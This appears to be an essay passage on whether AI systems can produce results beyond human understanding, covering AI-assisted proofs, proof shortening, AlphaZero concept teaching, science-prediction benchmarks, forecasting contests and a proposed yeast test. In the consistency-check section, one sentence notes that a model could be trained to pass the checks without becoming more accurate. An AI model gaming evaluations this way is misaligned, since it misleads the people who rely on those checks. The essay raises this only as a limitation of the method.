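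A defender of closure would need to find an idea that a machine can use but people cannot learn to use, even after years of teaching. The case would be stronger if the reason were known, such as a measured limit on working memory that no notation could get around. Deutsch would have to show why people's ability to extend their minds has no limit, since a list of ideas that people eventually understood cannot establish that they will understand every idea. Long proofs are good test cases because mathematicians can be sure that a result is true before they understand why.

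### Proofs that nobody can survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They listed more than 1,800 arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that one could shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours and extend the colouring to the original. The map would therefore not need a fifth colour, which contradicts the starting assumption. The computing took over 1,000 hours.

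Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He said that proofs had always been convincing, possible to formalize, and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read and check the whole argument. Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable. Mathematicians accepted it partly because they had evidence that computers work reliably, much as a physicist trusts an instrument.

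Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who sometimes announces a result without a proof that anyone else can follow. Simon has always been right, so people begin to accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, although we have better grounds for trusting a computer because people know how it works.

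Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, and doesn't determine whether it is one. This seems right if a proof is a chain of valid steps, since its validity doesn't depend on who can read it. But Tymoczko was right that people's reasons for believing the theorem had changed. With Lean, there is less reason for his worry about reliability. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound.

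Many human proofs are almost as hard to survey. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills well over 10,000 journal pages written by many mathematicians. *Pure maths in crisis?* (Freiberger, 2019) reports a talk in which Kevin Buzzard said that some proofs are understood by only one or two people in the world. Peter Scholze told Quanta Magazine in 2021 that one of his own proofs was so complicated that he doubted he could rebuild it in his head. He said it had so many moving parts that when he changed one, it was hard to know how far each of the others would shift.

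The four-colour proof has become shorter and more reliable. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the list of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof. People can follow the overall plan, but after 50 years nobody has a short explanation of why four colours are enough. There may be no short explanation to find, so this may not be a limit of the human mind.

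### Some short theorems have only long proofs

Some proofs will always be too long for people to read. Suppose that every provable statement of *n* symbols had a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols, where *f* is a formula that a computer can calculate. A computer could then decide whether a given statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement. So whatever formula we choose, some provable statements have no proof that short.

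Even if we chose a formula that allowed proofs too long to read in the age of the universe, some theorem would still need a longer one. Stronger axioms can make particular proofs much shorter, but the same argument applies to the new axioms.

This limit is real, but it applies to machines too. A faster machine could read somewhat longer proofs than we can, but other theorems would still be far beyond it. The argument also doesn't show that any theorem people care about is among them. When the only known proof of a theorem is too long to read, it may be the shortest there is, or there may be a shorter one that no one has found yet.

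### How the Riemann proof became shorter

When Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026, his note referred to a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure he said three days later was a joke. At that length, the proof would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day, so it had looked like a strong candidate for something people could never read. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him describing the written version as an "unreadable travesty of slop". Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he had expected the pedantic wording of the main theorem to make the joke obvious. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still gave the figure on 4 December.

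The first version of the Riemann proof really did contain 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a minute, for 40 hours a week and 48 weeks a year, would take about 150 years. But the number of lines is a poor measure of how difficult the ideas are. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* describes how Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem grew when Claude put it into Lean. The Lean version averaged about 100,000 lines for each of Wiles's pages, partly because he could cite earlier results that Claude had to prove in full. At the same rate, the Riemann proof would correspond to about 170 ordinary pages.

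Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions they made with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Techno-Science explains that it is safe to keep cutting because software can check after each change whether the proof still works. At one line a minute, a person could read the shortest version in about eight months.

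| Result | Earlier version | Shorter version | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general formula for fifth-degree equations | 500 pages, with a gap | 6 pages | 25 years |
| Four-colour theorem | Over 1,800 arrangements | 633 arrangements | About 20 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million lines | 76,000 lines | 5 days |

The five days are less impressive than they seem, because Alpöge had not cleaned up the code before releasing it. Still, more than 99% of the code was unnecessary, so its original length was a very poor measure of how hard the proof was to understand.

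A shorter program can still be hard to follow, so others have been writing the argument out in ordinary mathematics. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page account with help from Claude and two other AI systems, but it still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz reports two longer versions, one of 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and another of 1,155 pages by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did a large part of the work on both, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full.

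All these accounts help readers follow the steps of the proof, but an explanation of why the theorem holds may take longer. James Maynard said this explanation was what mathematicians had really wanted, since almost nobody had doubted the result. Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all. Alpöge hopes that someone will find a much simpler argument. In his announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that his intuition "insists it will be massively simplified, likely immediately". He has also said that the hypothesis "should be easy" and that it looks hard because of how mathematicians currently set up the problem.

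The simpler version of the hypothesis, for equations over finite number systems, provides a precedent. André Weil first proved it around 1940 using deep methods from algebraic geometry. In 1969, Stepanov found an elementary proof for an important class of these equations, so mathematicians in 1950 would have been wrong to conclude that such results required Weil's methods.

AI proofs are also hard to read because of how they are written. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* points out that human authors have usually spent months on approaches that failed. They know which steps matter and which are technical details, and they write with that in mind. Terence Tao calls this knowledge a proof's "penumbra". A file of code may contain every step of a proof without this knowledge, but readers can sometimes reconstruct it. Within weeks, Radziwiłł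 had summarised the argument of OpenAI's 49-page paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in half a page.

Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari disagreed. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right book in a library that holds every possible book. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on his blog Persiflage, he looked forward to mathematicians coming to understand the proof together. Releasing it early probably helped, since so many people started work on it at once.

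### A three-page proof about Landau–Siegel zeros

Mathematicians made faster progress with another of OpenAI's October results. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number very close to 1 at which a Dirichlet L-function, a relative of the zeta function, equals zero. Under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the important zeros have a real part of 1/2, so a zero near 1 would be about as far from there as possible and would greatly disturb the expected pattern of primes. Number theorists doubted that such zeros existed but could not rule them out, though Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal had spent decades trying.

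OpenAI's proof that there are none came out in early October. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians soon began posting simpler and simpler versions. Ben Green of the University of Oxford worked one out in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and Tao called it "particularly elegant". Several people then used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to refine Green's version. By 5 November, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, had a three-page version. He said he had been aiming to use more elementary tools, and the shorter length was a side effect.

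This suggests that the proof was never beyond human understanding. A specialist can follow a three-page argument that uses standard tools, however strange the first version looked. But the shorter proof doesn't show that people could have simplified the original without help. Green wrote that "no human originality is claimed" for his version, so the AI may have contributed most of the new ideas.

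Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who put together another version, says he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI system for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself and asks more questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, the AI has become one of the tools that extend a mathematician's mind.

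Such conversations may leave a mathematician feeling that they understand an argument without being able to use it. One test would be to ask the mathematician to adapt the argument to a new problem without the AI. Tao wants mathematicians to spend more effort on explaining results and less on being first. McBurnett quotes his phrase for the most valuable part of that work, giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

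### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people can learn ideas from a machine that cannot explain them. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It plays better than any person but outputs only moves and numbers.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for cases where the program clearly preferred one line of play to another. They then searched for a vector *v* that satisfied

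*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the network's list of numbers for a position in the better line and *z*⁻ is its list for the matching position in the worse one. They also required most of the entries in *v* to be zero, so that each vector would pick out something fairly specific. Each vector was a candidate for a concept, such as a kind of plan that AlphaZero likes.

The researchers then kept a candidate concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to others. The concept also had to fit patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than patterns in human games, which suggested that people did not already use it.

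Four leading grandmasters first chose moves, without help, in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally tried a new set. All four scored higher on the final set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player had only a dozen or so positions at each stage, so the smallest gain amounts to one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions in the final set.

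The experiment suggests that people can learn some of a machine's unfamiliar ideas from examples alone. The grandmasters learned to use ideas that no one had explained in words, whereas mathematicians have often followed every step of a proof without being able to use it elsewhere. But the filter removed concepts that the weaker program could not learn. The experiment therefore can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn, and those concepts matter most for cognitive closure.

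### What unreadable results tell us

An unreadable result is weak evidence of a permanent limit if most results that people eventually understand are also unreadable at first. Suppose that a share *c* of AI results is permanently beyond us, and that a share *u* of the others is still unexplained after some period of serious work. If a result is unexplained at that point, the chance that it will always be beyond us is

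*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*u*).

The table assumes that one result in 100 is permanently beyond us. The values of *u* are invented.

| Time since release | Understandable results still unexplained | Chance that an unexplained one is beyond us |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 90% | 1.1% |
| One month | 50% | 2% |
| Ten years | 5% | 17% |
| Fifty years | 1% | 50% |

When a result has gone unexplained for only a day, the chance that it is beyond human understanding is barely higher than it was before anyone looked at it. In early December 2026 the Riemann proof was two weeks old and people were already making progress with it, so it provides almost no evidence of a permanent limit. The Landau–Siegel proof was shortened from a machine's first draft to three pages in about a month, which is slight evidence against such a limit. Both results were famous and attracted many able people, but some of the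 hundreds of other proofs that OpenAI released may stay unexplained for years because nobody has tried very hard to read them.

The four-colour theorem has lacked a simple explanation for 50 years, which is some evidence that the explanation is beyond human understanding. But no machine has found one either, and cognitive closure would require a mind that had the explanation and could not pass it on to us. Suppose an AI system could explain the rest of graph theory to a good student but failed every time with this theorem, while still using its explanation to prove new results. That would be much stronger evidence of a limit on human understanding than 50 years of human failure.

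## Tasks beyond human scope and how to judge them

People may understand a result that they could never have produced. A task is beyond human scope if no person or team could do it in any practical time. One example is finding, with pencil and paper, the two 125-digit primes whose product is a given 250-digit number. Trying every possible factor would take far longer than the age of the universe. Checking an answer takes one long multiplication, made up of about 16,000 single-digit ones, which would take a little over four hours at one per second.

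Whether a task is beyond human scope depends on the tools people have, since researchers with enough computers have factored a number of that length. A fair test of what AI adds would compare it with people who have ordinary software but no AI.

Nobody can write an answer key in advance for a task beyond human scope, so testers need another way to tell whether an answer is right.

| How to check an answer | Example | Main weakness |
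|---|---|---|
| Run a program | Formal proof of an open problem | Few subjects have a suitable program |
| Wait for the result | Forecast of an experiment or election | Luck affects the score |
| Compare it with history | Rediscovering a theory from older texts | Later knowledge may leak in |
| Look for contradictions | Probabilities that should add up to 100% | Consistent answers can be wrong |

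### Open problems with a proof checker

Companies tend to announce the problems their AI systems solve but not the ones they don't, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addresses this by fixing a list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Some are obscure and may be easy, so he picked 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. It has one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours, with no internet access or human help.

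Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in its first run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, raised Astra's total to five. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

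One of the five, the first problem on Bloom's list, dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of two have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that for *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before Astra, the best construction had a largest number of about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that this percentage can be as small as we like, so the conjecture is false. Bloom then found what he considered a more natural way to describe the argument, using lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

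The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release that month. They don't count as benchmark scores because they weren't produced under the benchmark's limits. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the company had its model try about 4,000 problems, and groups the resulting manuscripts into 372 families. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made partial progress on about one problem in eleven. OpenAI didn't publish the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In the same article, Andrew Sutherland of MIT says that people should treat the claim that a single agent solved problems in one go as unverified until others can use the model.

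The benchmark may underestimate what models can do in mathematics, because a model has to formalise its proof as well as find it. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another set of open problems, where a program directly checks an answer such as a number or a graph. But most open problems ask for a general proof rather than an answer of that kind.

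Solving an open problem doesn't show that people couldn't have solved it. Adamczewski and Bloom also stress that the benchmark tests whether a system can solve problems, and people still had to choose them.

### Predicting the results of experiments

A scientist who has read thousands of papers may be able to guess how an experiment will turn out. A model has read far more, so it might guess better. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested this with BrainBench, a set of 200 questions. Each question shows two versions of the summary of a recent neuroscience paper, the original and one with a changed result, and the test-taker has to pick the original.

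The researchers didn't ask the models to choose. They measured each model's perplexity on both versions, which is

exp(average of −log *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's answer.

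The models averaged 81.4% and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The fifth of participants who rated themselves most expert on each question's topic did only slightly better, at 66.2%. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the altered result, so they must have used the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. Different models tended to find the same questions hard (average correlation 0.75), but the correlation between models and people was only 0.15, so a team of both might do better than either.

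It is less clear what kind of ability this is. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excel at BrainBench. They may be picking up statistical patterns in how neuroscience papers are written, without a scientist's understanding of the brain. A correct prediction is useful either way. But choosing between two results is much easier than thinking of an experiment worth doing, and BrainBench includes only experiments published in journals.

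Researchers have since built many tests of this kind, and *Predictive Credit* (2026) lists several, including one on the timing of scientific advances. The results are mixed. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on 405 tasks from recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry, and they were right only about 20% of the time. They were no more accurate when they were confident, so a scientist couldn't use their confidence to decide which predictions to trust. On BrainBench, confident answers were more often correct, though the tasks in the two tests are too different to compare the scores directly.

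Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had AI systems propose changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds, then ran the changed programs. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases. It was worse at predicting by how much, with an *R*² of 0.49, where 1 would mean that its predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the results. If the predictions and results follow bell curves, always running the idea the model rated highest would give √0.49, or 70%, of the best idea's improvement over the average idea. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't establish whether an experienced engineer would do better.

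Predictions of what researchers will study next are harder to score. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for up to five ideas in each of 52 topics and had other models judge whether later papers matched them. An older model, Qwen2.5, scored higher than GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader, and broader forecasts match more papers. Even a precise match would be poor evidence that a model can see connections people can't, since people later made the same connection.

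### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting contests avoid some of these problems because nobody knows the answers when the questions are set. Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting website, said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

The gap seems to have closed sooner. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI was level with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a changing set of questions.

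Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, explains that "level" means statistically indistinguishable. The forecaster compares tournaments to exhibition matches and thinks their results don't prove that AI is generally as good as people. AI's main advantage is how much research it can do. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's files.

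Betting profits are also weaker evidence than they seem. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. At fair odds, any betting strategy has at most a 35 in 1.94 million chance of doing this, or about 1 in 55,000. If a million people tried, about 18 could succeed by luck, and newspapers would report on those 18.

AI has a weaker record on conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still think the best people are ahead. This matters for science because the hypothesis that patients will improve if they take a drug is a conditional forecast.

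### When chance limits everyone

Some events are hard to predict because we lack information, and others because they are partly random. Even a very intelligent forecaster can't reliably call a fair coin toss. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that skilled people are already close to this kind of limit in some fields, including geopolitical forecasting. They therefore expected AI not to do meaningfully better in those fields than trained people, especially teams of them.

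A common scoring rule makes the argument precise. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Skill can reduce only the first part. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and someone who says 60% expects 0.22. It would take about 340 independent forecasts on questions like these for that gap to be twice its typical random error, so even a perfect forecaster could lose a short tournament.

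However, *q* depends on what information is available. A candidate may seem to have a 70% chance of winning to someone who reads the national polls, and a 90% chance to someone who also has reliable local results in Amharic. By reading more, an AI system could lower the limit itself, from 0.21 to 0.09 in this example. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for events that depend on accidents than for events where useful evidence exists but few people have time to find it.

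The forecasting results don't yet refute the prediction that AI won't clearly outperform the best human forecasters. We would expect AI to draw with superforecasters if both were near the limit of forecasting accuracy, and one tournament win could be luck. But AI could also still be improving towards a clear lead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* notes that current agents still can't open some web pages and make mistakes with probability. If agents can match the best people despite these faults, fixing the faults may put AI ahead. The prediction would be wrong if AI beat teams of superforecasters by a clear margin over many hundreds of questions.

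At least in neuroscience, experts predicted far fewer study results than was possible. They scored 63.4% on BrainBench, while the models scored 81.4%.

### The Einstein test

Testers can use past discoveries instead of waiting for new ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that passed would be artificial general intelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

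By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. He had also predicted that the sun's gravity bends starlight, though by only half the right amount. The system would therefore start with several of the ideas behind general relativity. Its answer would be easy to check, because a correct theory should give the full bending and explain why the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts.

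Experiments with models trained on older text have had more modest aims. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a simple model of word associations on summaries of materials science papers published before a given date. They used it to list materials that resembled known thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity, but that nobody had yet studied for this purpose. Over the next five years, researchers studied the top 50 materials about eight times as often as ones picked at random. More recently, Uzunoglu and colleagues' models proposed materials that entered a database after the training examples. In both experiments, people had already chosen the kind of answer to look for, whereas general relativity required a new way of thinking about gravity.

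The test is worthless if the system has seen the answer. Suppose its training data contain ten million documents, and one in 10,000 was written after the cutoff but has an earlier date. That leaves 1,000 later documents, and a few could be enough to reveal the theory. A book from 1905 may also have a modern introduction. Forecasting companies face a similar risk when they test agents on past events, because they can remove recent news from the context but not from the weights.

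People can leak the answer too. Someone who knows general relativity may give the system the right papers on geometry, or keep asking until it produces something promising. Testers can look for leaks by asking about unrelated later events, such as the outcome of the First World War, but a model that can't answer those questions may still have been trained on text about relativity. Testers should also set the instructions and the number of attempts beforehand, and count the wrong theories as well as the right one.

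Wolf suggested using a recent discovery that a model can't know about yet. Testers could then use an ordinary modern model instead of training one on the limited text from before 1911. The question about bacterial DNA that the London researchers gave to Co-Scientist was a small test of this kind.

Passing the Einstein test would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would only match what a person has already done.

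### Looking for contradictions

Sometimes an answer can't be checked by running a program, waiting for a result or consulting history. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes looking for contradictions between answers instead. Even if nobody can tell whether a single answer is right, people may know a rule that several answers must obey together.

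The world record for the 100 metres can only get faster. If a model predicts a record of 9.50 seconds for 2030 and 9.55 for 2035, we know without waiting for either year that at least one forecast is wrong. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when forecasting sports records. They also found a chess program that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to his record.

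Contradictory probabilities can also cost money. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, and will bet at those odds. The forecaster would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Only one ticket will pay out, so the forecaster loses 20 cents either way.

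Checking a model's answers for consistency can find mistakes but can't establish that an answer is right. A model that gives a 1% chance of rain and a 99% chance of no rain every day in Bergen is consistent, because the probabilities add up to 100%, but it is wrong, because Bergen gets rain on most days. A developer could also train a model to pass the checks without making it any more accurate. And people have to supply the rules, so the checks will miss any mistake that doesn't break a rule they know.

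### A complete test

None of these methods alone can show that a system finds connections people cannot, but a test could combine them. Yeast would suit such a test because a laboratory can find out within days how a chemical affects its growth.

Independent biologists would write 100 questions that nobody could yet answer, each asking which known compound would help yeast survive a particular stress, and why. They would mix in 20 more questions that other specialists had already answered but not published or shared with any AI service. Both sides would get the same collection of papers, and the model's training would have to end before anyone wrote the questions.

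For each question, a team of five specialists from different fields would have two weeks with ordinary search and statistics software, but no language model. The AI system would have the same time and software, with no human help. For 120 questions, the specialists' work would total about 25 person-years. The organisers would also have to record how much computing the AI system used, since it may be able to run thousands of copies of itself during the two weeks.

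Each side could give up to three answers per question. An answer would name a compound, the published findings that it connects and the probability that it will work. Laboratories would test these compounds alongside others picked at random, without knowing who had proposed them, and a second laboratory would repeat any successful tests. To check the reasoning, the laboratories would also block the proposed mechanism and see whether the benefit disappeared. Reviewers would search for earlier publications of the same idea. A side would score a point for a question if at least one of its answers was new and worked for the stated reason. Brier scores would measure how closely its stated probabilities matched the results.

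The comparison would depend on the questions that only one side solved. Suppose that the AI system alone solved 25 of the 100 and the people alone solved 10. If the two sides were equally good, the AI system would have about a 1 in 120 chance of getting at least 25 of those 35.

Such a result would show that the system was better at finding connections in two weeks. To find out whether people *cannot* find them, the organisers would pick ten of the 25 at random and give each to a new team for a year, still without AI. If a team failed, they would give it just the relevant papers, and then, if necessary, a full explanation. Success with the right papers would suggest that the team had failed earlier because it had too much to read, or no reason to connect those papers. If a team still couldn't use the connection in a new experiment after months of teaching, that would be evidence of a deeper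 limit.

The system would fail the first stage if its lead over the human teams could easily be due to chance, or if its compounds worked no more often than random ones. It would fail the second if the new teams found most of the ten connections within the year. If the original teams solved fewer than, say, five of the 20 questions that other specialists had answered, they would be too weak a comparison group, and the organisers would have to recruit better teams and start again. The organisers would publish these criteria before the test and every answer afterwards, including the wrong ones.
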